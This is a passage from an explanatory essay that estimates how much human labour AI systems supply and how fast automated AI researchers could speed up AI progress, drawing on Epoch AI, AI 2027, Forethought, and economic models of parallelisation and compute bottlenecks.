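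These figures already account for round-the-clock work, since they divide the tokens from a 24-hour day by those in an eight-hour workday. They leave out only the extra work done on weekends and holidays. A person who works 2,000 hours a year works 250 eight-hour days, so 7 million workers on duty every day of the year do the work of about 10 million employees.

For a given number of tokens per day, the speed of each copy doesn't change the estimated total labour. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day is 220 million per second, which could come from 2.2 million copies writing 100 tokens per second or 4.4 million writing 50. By the median estimate, each copy would do the work of about three people in the first case and half as much in the second. Epoch AI acknowledges that it glossed over how fast the systems run.

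An older method, which compares the computing power of chips and brains, gives a much lower estimate. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, OpenAI's chips could match only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as 500 times smaller than its own estimate, although it is closer to 70 times smaller than Epoch's median of 7 million. The 100,000 figure also assumes that the brains work around the clock, and the chips would match about 350,000 people working eight hours a day.

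These numbers don't count the jobs AI could take over, because GPT-5 could not do many of the tasks in most jobs, however many tokens it used. Seven million is small compared with the world's workforce, but the leading AI companies together employed only about 10,000 people by Epoch AI's estimate. The same labour would therefore matter far more if it all went into AI research and could do that work.

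The same exchange rates give a rough estimate of the human labour equivalent to the Navier–Stokes effort, in which OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. At 240,000 tokens per working day, that is about 2,200 person-years of thought. At GPT-5's rates on METR's tasks, it is between 65 and 650 person-years. Those tasks were in software, and the agents used a different model, so even this range may be too narrow.

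Token use per working day may have risen since. In 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave examples of Claude Opus 4.7 doing analysts' work, such as turning spreadsheets into dashboards and building financial models. Roughly eight hours' worth of this work cost $7 to $30 in tokens. At about $1 per million tokens, that is 7 to 30 million tokens per working day, several times GPT-5's range. At that rate, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025 would have matched the labour of only about 0.6 to 2.7 million workers.

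That comparison is probably too pessimistic. In the 2026 examples, most of the tokens were read by the model, not written by it. An agent on a long task rereads the record of its work at every step, so the same text is counted many times, even though rereading stored text takes little compute. A fair estimate would count reading and writing separately. But analysts' work of this kind is easy to divide and check. Work that needs more judgement could take more tokens per day, and so could work that customers often reject, because the rejected attempts also use tokens.

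### How fast AI labour is growing

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the growth of AI labour from two trends. First, the price of a given level of ability has fallen roughly tenfold per year. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5, and less than three years later, a model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04. Second, the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold per year. Together, these trends allow the number of copies at a fixed level of ability to grow 25-fold per year. According to an informal estimate from Anthropic, better prompting, tools and other improvements made after the main training run might add another factor of three, raising the rate to 75-fold.

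The number of human researchers grows by at most about 4% per year. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI labour is growing 600 times as fast, comparing that 4% with an increase of 2,400% (25-fold) per year. At these rates, AI labour doubles in about 11 weeks and the number of human researchers doubles in 18 years. If AI systems did the work of 100,000 researchers and their labour kept growing 25-fold per year, they would match the world's 10 million or so human researchers after about 17 months.

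The estimate of 25 may be too high because prices fall partly through improvements in chips, which the growth of computing power already includes. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's own figure, chips deliver about 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year, and removing this overlap lowers the 25 to about 18. Shrinking profit margins could also account for some of the fall in prices.

They also support the tenfold figure with a rule of thumb that doubling the effective computing power used in training halves the cost of running a model of the same ability. That computing power grows about tenfold per year. But in a footnote they derive a less favourable rule for language models, in which halving the cost requires quadrupling effective computing power. Under that rule, each year running costs would fall only about threefold and AI labour would grow about eightfold. The estimate also assumes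 that the number of tokens per task stays constant. If models need more tokens for the harder work they take on, labour grows more slowly than the supply of tokens.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25 is more likely to be too low than too high, because a company can use better training to make its copies smarter instead of cheaper. They do not estimate the size of that gain. Their guesses for future growth, below, depend on how long computing power can keep growing and on whether AI systems speed up their own improvement.

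| Scenario | Growth in AI research labour per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Coming decade, AI does not speed up its own improvement | at least 12x | at least 10¹¹ |
| Coming decade, AI speeds up its own improvement | at least 50x | at least 10¹⁷ |
| Decade after AI matches human researchers, conservative | 5x | about 10⁷ |
| Decade after AI matches human researchers, aggressive | 25x | about 10¹⁴ |

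Even at the slowest of these rates, AI labour doubles about every five months. The ten-year totals are much less certain, because a small error in an annual rate compounds over ten years.

An increase in AI labour does not allow an equal increase in speed. A company with 25 times as many chips could run 25 times as many copies at the same speed. If it instead kept the number of copies fixed, Steinhardt's rule implies that each could run only about 8.5 times as fast.

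## Is one fast worker worth more than many at normal speed?

Running AI copies faster reduces the total labour that a set of chips can supply, by more than nine tenths in Dean's example of 1,000 chips. A company might still choose to do it, because some steps in a job cannot begin until others have finished. Fifty workers at normal speed therefore cannot always match one equally skilled worker who is 50 times as fast, whereas the fast worker can do all 50 of their jobs one after another in the same total time.

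### Work that must happen in order

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl considered how far extra processors can speed up a program. His reasoning, now known as Amdahl's law, applies equally well to people. If N workers can divide a share p of a job among themselves, but the rest has to happen in order, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a research project takes one person 100 days. Eighty days of the work can be divided freely among workers, and the other 20 consist of steps that must be done in order, such as interpreting one result before choosing the next experiment. Fifty workers finish the divisible part in 1.6 days but still need 20 days for the rest, so the project takes 21.6 days, a speedup of about 4.6 times. Even unlimited workers could not get below 20 days. One worker at 50 times normal speed would finish the whole project in two days.

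The fast worker's advantage shrinks if some of the ordered steps consist of waiting, which takes equally long for everyone. The last column of the table assumes that 10 of the 20 ordered days are spent waiting for a training run.

| Workforce | Days if everything is work | Days if 10 are a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 worker at normal speed | 100 | 100 |
| 50 workers at normal speed | 21.6 | 21.6 |
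| 1 worker at 50x | 2 | 11.8 |
| 50 workers at 50x | 0.4 | 10.2 |

A blog post called *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* used that law to challenge the AI 2027 scenario's forecasts. If AI gave no help with activities that make up 1% of AI research, progress could speed up at most 100-fold, however well AI did the other 99%. But the scenario's superhuman AI researcher can, by definition, do the whole job of the best human researcher faster. At 30 times human speed, even a step that can't be divided among workers takes a thirtieth of the time. The critic acknowledged in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* having misunderstood what the scenario meant by such a researcher, but still found the very high speedups hard to accept. For researchers like these, Amdahl's law applies only to steps that their speed does not affect, such as training runs and decisions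 that people keep for themselves.

Amdahl's law also assumes that more of one kind of work cannot make up for less of another. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and AI lets them produce eight times as much code. Under Amdahl's law, their work speeds up by a factor of 1.8, and even instant coding would only double their speed. METR (2026) instead uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula in which inputs can partly replace each other. Research output then rises by a factor of 2.8, the square root of eight. The higher figure is right only if researchers can use extra code to reduce their other work, for example by running a quick test instead of working out its likely result.

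### Duplicated work and coordination

Even work that many people can do at once becomes less efficient as their number grows. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) compares research with manufacturing. A manufacturer that doubles all its inputs can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do the same things twice. But in research, two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm between them.

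Copies of one AI model may be especially prone to this because they have the same habits of thought. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein. He expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones, since developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain.

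*AgentRxiv* (2025) reports a small test in which three automated laboratories of AI agents worked in parallel and wrote 40 papers each. They reached given levels of accuracy sooner than a single laboratory, but they cost $280 instead of $92, and some of their work was redundant. They took about 55 hours on average, compared with 51 for the single laboratory, because they competed for computing resources, although one finished in 42 hours.

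The number of pairs of workers who may need to talk also grows faster than the team. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. AI copies have some of the same trouble, as when the copies translating Bun discarded one another's changes. But unlike people, as Trammell notes, new copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training.

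Forecasters sum up these losses in the parallelisation exponent, λ. If a workforce becomes N times as large, its rate of progress is multiplied by N to the power λ. At λ = 1, progress grows in proportion to the workforce, and at λ = 0, extra workers add nothing. With λ at 0.4, 50 times as many workers produce about 4.8 times the original progress, while the original workforce running at 50 times the speed could produce up to 50 times the original progress if nothing else limits it.

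| λ | Progress with twice the workers | Progress with 50 times the workers | Increase in workers needed to match 50x speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15x | 2.2x | 310 million-fold |
| 0.4 | 1.3x | 4.8x | 18,000-fold |
| 0.55 | 1.5x | 8.6x | 1,200-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.6x | 15x | 270-fold |
| 1 | 2x | 50x | 50-fold |

The exponent that penalises adding parallel workers is easy to misapply. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* describes a case in which AI takes over coding, so the same researchers work twice as fast. The number of parallel workers hasn't increased, so a growth model should not apply the penalty to this gain.

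### How much is known about λ

Little evidence supports any of these values. The assumptions in Greenblatt and Lifland's 2025 post, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, correspond to a λ of about 0.7 for a company growing from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for one growing from 4,000 to 200,000. They chose these numbers to be cautious and did not derive them from data. One commenter on the post used 0.4 as roughly the harshest penalty they had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering. Other guesses in the takeoff debate include 0.55 and values as low as 0.2.

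Data on human researchers may also mislead. When a field expands quickly, it hires less able people and pays higher salaries, so each extra dollar or worker seems to achieve less. This looks like a parallelisation penalty, but AI copies do not get worse as their number grows. Equipment shortages and the tendency of ideas to become harder to find can also look like a parallelisation penalty.

A single exponent λ is also unlikely to hold for workforces of every size. At λ = 0.4, a thousand researchers would achieve only as much as one researcher of average skill working 16 times as fast, which seems far too little for a leading AI company. But the same exponent implies that a thousand researchers are worth a hundred working 2.5 times as fast, which is quite believable. So λ probably falls as a workforce grows, and the millions of copies in some forecasts are far outside the range of human experience.

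Trammell goes further and argues that any given set of tools limits how many researchers can contribute at all. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they will not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Better tools raise the limit. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and his examples include software that coordinates teams of AI agents. He says the strength of these limits has barely been studied.

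He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers could then see when extra agents begin to duplicate work. A passage from his underlying paper, quoted in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, also suggests looking at past improvements to NanoGPT. Different teams could have found these improvements at the same time if each works well without the others, but researchers probably had to find them in order if they help only in combination.

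Fairly small differences in λ can determine whether speed or numbers is the better choice. Dean's slow configuration runs 440 times as many copies as the fast one, each at one-thirtieth of the speed. At λ = 0.4, the extra copies multiply progress by 11, so the fast configuration makes 2.6 times as much progress as the slow one. At λ = 0.7, they multiply it by 71, so the slow configuration makes 2.4 times as much as the fast one. The two are equal at a λ of about 0.56, well within the range of guesses. A company could also choose something in between, and if λ falls as numbers grow, it would have less reason to choose the slow extreme.

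### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

No company has yet employed researchers who work 50 times as fast as people, so Greenblatt and Lifland instead ask how much a company would lose if its researchers were 50 times slower. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
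| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | The level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. AutomatedCorp is the same company, but with 200,000 AI researchers working at 50 times human speed. They get 50 years of working time in each calendar year, but the company's chips do no more computing than before, so the researchers have only a fiftieth as much computing for each year they work. The 50x already includes working around the clock and some gains from better coordination. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore any limits on how quickly a training run can finish, so that only the total amount of computing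 matters.

They guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week, so SlowCorp makes at most about a tenth as much progress with the same computing. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp changes speed by the same factor of 50 and changes staff by more. They conclude that AutomatedCorp should make at least roughly ten times as much progress as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times.

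The argument already gives computing a large role in progress. At λ = 0.7, a fifth of the staff supplies about a third of the labour. Since SlowCorp also has 50 times less time, it has about 150 times less effective labour than NormalCorp, before counting any difference in quality, yet its progress is only ten times slower. If progress responds to labour in the same way between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, a 50-fold increase in speed alone would make progress about six times as fast. A 50-fold increase in staff alone, at λ = 0.3, would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. On these assumptions, most of AutomatedCorp's gain comes from speed.

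The inference depends on the two steps being symmetrical. Greenblatt and Lifland defend this by imagining aliens who are 50 times slower than people and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. The aliens could run the same thought experiment, and their step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp would be much like our step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Unless we have reason to think the benefits of speed run out just above the human level, we should expect similar gains.

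One possible reason is that companies balance their spending on staff and computing. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat with land and water. A farmer with a hundredth of the water grows far less wheat, but one with 100 times the water gains little without more land. They doubt that this matters much for AI, because the computing used in research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after the AlexNet image-recognition system, without either input becoming useless without more of the other. They add that companies cannot buy faster researchers, so existing spending is weak evidence of what such researchers would be worth.

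A commenter replied that this growth happened gradually, which gave researchers time to adapt, whereas SlowCorp suddenly has 625,000 H100s per researcher and no methods designed to use them. If AI research had always had so few people and so many chips, SlowCorp's training runs would finish faster and it would have automated more of its routine experiments. It would still lag behind NormalCorp, but by less, though the commenter could not guess how much less. This seems a serious problem for the tenfold figure, because some of SlowCorp's loss would come from the sudden change, and reversing the change in labour would not produce a matching gain.

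Another commenter argued that the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models matters, not the total amount of computing. The largest models have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments has not grown ten-million-fold. A reply suggested that AutomatedCorp could work on smaller models. If it aimed for training runs perhaps a thousand times smaller, it would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress but could run many more experiments near that size.

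This works only if AI researchers can learn enough from small models. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, kept working as models grew, but many other ideas worked in small models and failed in larger ones. The commenter doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models as small as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were also unsure how far small experiments could replace large ones, and said that some algorithms work only at large scale.

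SlowCorp's one-week deadline also complicates the comparison. People take time to start a project and to switch between tasks, so they may do much more than 52 times as much in a year as in a week. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. They add that people may likewise do more than 50 times as much in 50 years as in one, but concede that, given how people work, the one-week deadline probably hurts productivity more than the 50-year deadline helps it.

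These objections weaken the case for a tenfold gain more than the case for a large one. The initial tenfold loss was itself a guess, so the argument mainly shows that it is inconsistent to think slower researchers would be crippling but faster ones would hardly help, unless there is a reason for the difference. One commenter suggested a possible reason: with a fixed supply of chips, faster researchers mostly have more time to think between experiments, and the value of extra thinking may fall steeply. Another commenter expected so much duplicated work that a tenfold gain seemed more likely than a 20-fold one.

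### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, makes a stronger claim for speed over numbers. Liang argues that each new idea depends on understanding the one before, so faster thinking produces new ideas sooner but adding AI agents does not. On this view, an AI system that thinks 100 times as fast as a human researcher could reach in a few days a series of insights that would take the human a year.

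The paper's model is mainly about people who direct AI agents. It treats a task as a series of decisions, some of which are "novel", meaning the agent cannot predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, divide up the task, check the results and correct mistakes. Each takes effort in proportion to the task's length. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, but a task twice as long still takes twice as much human effort. Liang likens the novel share of a task to the serial share in Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work is novel, even unlimited agents can speed it up at most tenfold.

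This result follows almost directly from five assumptions:

- Decisions are roughly independent of one another.
- Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share stays constant.
- Longer outputs take more effort to check.
- The person knows what they want before the task starts.
- The agent does not learn during the task.

Liang thinks the last assumption is the most likely to fail. If an agent learned from each answer, so that the novel share fell steadily as it worked, the effort of specifying decisions could grow far more slowly than the task.

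Liang simulated four kinds of agent on tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions. In every case, human effort grew in proportion to the length of the task. The simulations use no real AI agents and assume that each decision takes effort, so, as Liang acknowledges, they check the algebra but don't test the assumptions. The paper also cites real studies, including a METR trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. Liang attributes the slowdown to the novelty of their tasks but doesn't measure that novelty separately, and the trial used tools from 2025.

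The claim about speed has even less support. Liang extends the idea of a novel share from human effort to an AI system's own thinking, without deriving the claim from the equations or simulating it. If insights do come in sequence, we can reasonably expect a faster thinker to reach them sooner. But the claim that extra agents do not help is hard to reconcile with the Navier–Stokes effort. At the same average rate, a single agent would have needed about a century to write as many tokens as OpenAI's 10,000 agents did. Many of those tokens were probably redundant, so one agent might have needed far fewer, but it would have had to try one by one the approaches that the groups explored simultaneously.

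Mathematics suits large numbers of agents because a computer can check a proof, and Liang allows that agents may escape the bottleneck in such fields. Where progress depends on experiments, the time they take limits how much a faster researcher can speed it up. If each of ten successive insights depends on a week-long experiment, reaching the last one takes at least ten weeks, however fast the researcher thinks.

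## How much would fast AI researchers speed up AI research?

Much AI research is a repeated cycle of choosing an idea, writing code to test it, running an experiment on the company's chips and analysing the result, which suggests what to try next. Faster labour shortens every step except the experiment. The table shows invented but plausible times for one cycle, in hours.

| Step | People do everything | AI writes code 100x as fast, people do the rest | AI does everything at 30x |
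|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an idea | 8 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Write and debug code | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Run the experiment | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Analyse the result | 8 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Whole cycle | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| Speed-up | 1x | 1.5x | 2.4x |

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders, through their combined speed, numbers and skill, would make coding experiments 100 times as fast. That would make the whole research cycle only 1.5 times as fast. If AI also did all the thinking, running the experiment would take up 95% of the cycle.

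Even the 2.4x speedup requires running 2.4 times as many experiments a week, and a busy company has few spare chips. The chips run one team's experiments while another team writes code, so if every team codes faster, experiments will have to wait for chips. One researcher in Forethought's interviews said there was already a backlog.

Experiment compute, the computing power used to test research ideas, already makes up most of the compute used in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.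 Based on the OpenAI estimate, a company that gave up final training runs would gain only a ninth more compute for experiments.

AI researchers also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues think AI labour still accounts for a small share of research spending.

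### From 30 times the speed to 7 times the progress

Like AutomatedCorp's staff, a researcher who works 30 times as fast as a person has less compute for experiments per unit of their own time. With 300 chips, a person has 300 chip-weeks for each week's worth of work, while the fast researcher has 10.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI doing research than with people alone. For AI that works 30 times as fast as people, they first estimate how much a researcher would achieve with a thirtieth of the compute, then multiply by 30 because the work takes a thirtieth of the time.

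The evidence came from two informal polls. In a Twitter poll, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times as much compute, and the median answer was towards the high end of 1.2 to 2 times. In a Slack poll, six AI safety researchers answered the same question with a median of 1.18 times. They also estimated that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 60% of their current pace. Only these six researchers answered a question about having less compute, so the estimate depends on them.

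Kokotajlo and Lifland thought researchers at leading AI companies rely more on compute than those six did, so they lowered the 60% to 40%. They then extrapolated from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth and got 22%. Thirty times 22% is 6.6, which they rounded to 7.

The extrapolated 22% is slightly pessimistic if every tenfold cut in compute leaves 40% of the pace. In that case, a cut by a factor of k leaves k to the power −0.4, so a thirtyfold cut leaves about 26% and the multiplier is nearly 8. The 22% would be right if cuts reduced the pace by a larger proportion as compute became scarcer, which is plausible. The starting figure matters much more than this correction, as the table shows by applying the same rule to other answers.

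| Pace with a tenth of the compute | Pace with a thirtieth | Progress multiplier at 30x speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 30 |
| 60% (median of the six) | 47% | 14 |
| 40% (after the adjustment) | 26% | 7.8 |
| 20% | 9% | 2.8 |

The Slack answers ranged from 20% to 100%, so they fit almost any multiplier from 3 to 30. The multiplier of 7 is close to the sixfold gain that the SlowCorp comparison implies for a 50-fold increase in speed, but that comparison also rests on a guess.

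The polls also leave out how long each experiment takes. A person who loses nine tenths of their chips can still run a small experiment overnight. An AI researcher working at 30 times human speed keeps all the chips, but for it an overnight run lasts as long as two or three weeks would for a person. Spreading each experiment over more chips would shorten the wait, but only up to a point, because training steps have to happen in order.

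### Multipliers of 5 and 25

In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder can write and run experiments as well as the best engineers and 30 times as fast. Many copies can work at once, but people still choose most of the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much these coders would speed up research through each of five factors.

| Factor | Guessed effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Moving chips to the most urgent project | 1.5x to 3x |
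| Running smaller experiments | 1.2x to 2x |
| Wasting less compute | 1.2x to 2x |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8x to 1x |

The factors combine to a speedup of 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, and the final forecast was 5. The largest gain comes from moving chips between projects. If a company today gave its best team all its chips instead of a fifth of them, the team might go only 1.5 times as fast, because there would be little important work for the chips while the team wrote code. With almost instant coding, the team could keep all the chips in use and go about five times as fast. The company as a whole would gain less, since its other projects would have to wait.

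A superhuman AI researcher also chooses the experiments. For this case, Kokotajlo and Lifland started with the sevenfold gain from speed. They guessed that having 30 times as many researchers would triple progress, since they could plan each experiment more carefully and pursue research that needs few chips.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiplied their estimate by 2.5 to account for every researcher being as good as the company's best. They based this on a survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company would progress 6.25 times as fast if all its researchers matched its best than if they all matched its median. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a company with today's mix of talent is halfway between the two on a multiplicative scale, which gives 2.5, the square root of 6.25. Finally, they roughly halved the total because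 the copies would think alike. The result was 26, and they settled on 25.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had also tried extending the method that produced the 5, multiplying it by seven further factors, including better debugging and better judgement about what to test. This gave 417, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. They rejected it because it "feels too high". That seems right, but the 5 for superhuman coders came from the same method and may also be too high. They acknowledge this, and say that other uses of superhuman coders, which they left out, could push the 5 up.

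The scenario's later systems have multipliers of 250 and 2,000. The multiplier of 250 is for AI researchers that meet the same requirements for speed and numbers as before, so the tenfold increase comes from the quality of their work. The forecast assumes that AI could become at least a thousand times better than the best people at choosing experiments, though nobody has measured this. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland published a new model and added a disclaimer that the old forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

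### What AI researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine replacing each of their colleagues with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much labour. It would get extra chips to run the copies, while compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate. The table gives their answers as multiples of the normal pace.

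| Researcher | A project they had worked on | AI progress overall | Experiments without bugs | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x to 3x | 1.3x | 1.05x |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 3.3x | 1.5x to 2x | more than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, perhaps far more | 20x | 2x to 5x | 10x |
| 4 | 10x | 2.5x to 10x | 2x to 5x | very large |
| 5 | no estimate | 3x to 10x | 1.05x | 1.15x to 1.2x |

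Estimates of the speedup in overall progress ranged from about 1.5x to 20x, and Kokotajlo and Lifland put the typical answer at 5x. That is a small speedup for 900 times the labour, and most of the five respondents said the main reason was how long experiments take to run.

The interviewees disagreed about whether the speedup would last. Researcher 4 thought three years of progress might take less than four months, but ten years of progress would still take three or four years. Researcher 5 expected three years of progress to take one year and ten years of progress to take only one or two. One interviewee thought the easy improvements would run out without more compute. Another expected a new paradigm, comparable to the discovery of transformers, that would open up more exploratory work.

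The answers are also hard to reconcile. Researcher 3 estimated four separate savings on experiments that multiply to at least 400x, but expected progress to be only 20 times as fast. Researcher 5's four savings multiply to about 1.5x, but they expected 3x to 10x overall. All five researchers came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks they represent people who expect fairly rapid progress.

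Kokotajlo and Lifland also used these interviews to estimate their multiplier of 25 in another way. They doubled the typical 5x because about half of AI progress came from growing training compute, which the extra labour would not speed up. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 for quality and got 24. They found the agreement between the two estimates reassuring, but both use the 2.5, so they are not independent. The 24 also leaves out the halving for copies that think alike, which would reduce it to about 12.

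Field and colleagues' 2025 interviews with 25 researchers don't provide a multiplier, but they show which limits researchers had in mind. Participants cited compute as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. If they are right, AI may code very fast for some time while people still choose the experiments. *AI 2027* uses a multiplier of 5 rather than 25 for that situation.

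This gap may already be narrowing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and a single decision tests much less than a research programme would. The 25 interviewees, out of 182 people invited, were not a random sample either, and researchers at leading companies were more likely than academics to see a clear path to automated research.

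### Getting more from the same chips

Fast researchers could partly make up for scarce compute by learning more from each experiment. Suppose a team has ten ideas to test, and each test takes 1,000 chip-hours. Two tests fail because of bugs and have to be rerun, so the team uses 12,000 chip-hours. AI workers who checked all the code beforehand would save 2,000. If they also watched every run and stopped six of the ten a quarter of the way through because the ideas were clearly not working, they would save another 4,500. Running all the tests at half the size would then halve the remaining 5,500 to 2,750, so the same chips could test more than four times as many ideas.

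These savings overlap. A team that already watches its runs would probably catch the two buggy ones a quarter of the way through, so bug-free code would save it 500 chip-hours instead of 2,000. Multiplying separate estimates therefore exaggerates the total, which may partly explain why one method gave 417.

The savings are likely to be largest for small experiments, where writing the code takes most of the time. Teams usually find bugs at small scale before they start a large run, so there is less to save on large runs. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that noisy results limit how well anyone can choose experiments. Another thought that AI could choose them much better than people by reading the entire research literature.

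Some research needs little compute. One interviewee said that fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose) is limited more by a shortage of talent than by a shortage of chips. Large numbers of AI workers could also write better prompts and supporting software, or produce high-quality text for training the next model.

Smaller experiments help only if their results also hold in large models, and commenters questioned whether they would in the case of AutomatedCorp. Josephson, in a guest post for Epoch AI, calls this question a key crux of the debate. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training on human feedback, which worked well on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2.

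Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from history that large experiments are not essential. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments close to that size. Algorithmic progress did not slow, as it should have if such experiments were the bottleneck.

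Later work weakens this argument. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured progress may come from a handful of innovations that help more as training runs grow. If so, some of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of discoveries came from larger models, and would stop if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues accept that large models have benefited more, but note that researchers may have found these methods because their models were growing. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different ones.

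### Can labour replace compute?

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, progress has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks uses a standard formula that gives labour and compute equal weight:

pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

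With compute fixed at 1, the formula gives the following multipliers.

| σ | 30 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9x | 2x | 2x |
| 0.71 | 3.2x | 4.8x | 5.7x |
| 0.83 | 4.1x | 10x | 32x |
| 0.91 | 4.7x | 17x | 1,024x |
| 1 | 5.5x | 30x | no ceiling |

With 30 times the labour, the value of σ makes only a moderate difference. With 900 times, the results run from 2x to 30x, about as wide as the range of answers in Forethought's interviews. The constant rule that turned *AI 2027*'s 40% into nearly 8x is the same formula with σ at 1 and a weight of 0.6 on labour.

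An estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at about 0.7, which would cap AI progress at five or six times its current pace. Forethought's note argues that this is a poor guide to AI research. Such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not faster or smarter ones. Over longer periods, σ tends to be higher because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and fast AI workers might find these in days or weeks. The note's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1, based largely on the judgement that a ceiling below 10x is implausible, and one below 30x probably is too.

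*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate σ from the spending of AI companies, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, and at that value compute would not impose a ceiling.

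However, the largest models also grew, so experiments near their size took more compute. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments it allowed, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments that a company can run. The second estimate depends on measuring that number, so they warn that it could be badly wrong. The first estimate falls from above the crucial value of 1 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently.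 Their data also count employees, so they provide little evidence about the effect of making each one faster.

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. The paper suggests randomly varying how much labour and compute research teams get, perhaps using AI workers instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Ho and Whitfill likewise argue that only experiments are likely to advance the debate much. A more recent economic model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves the experiment-compute bottleneck to future research.

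### Waiting for the next model

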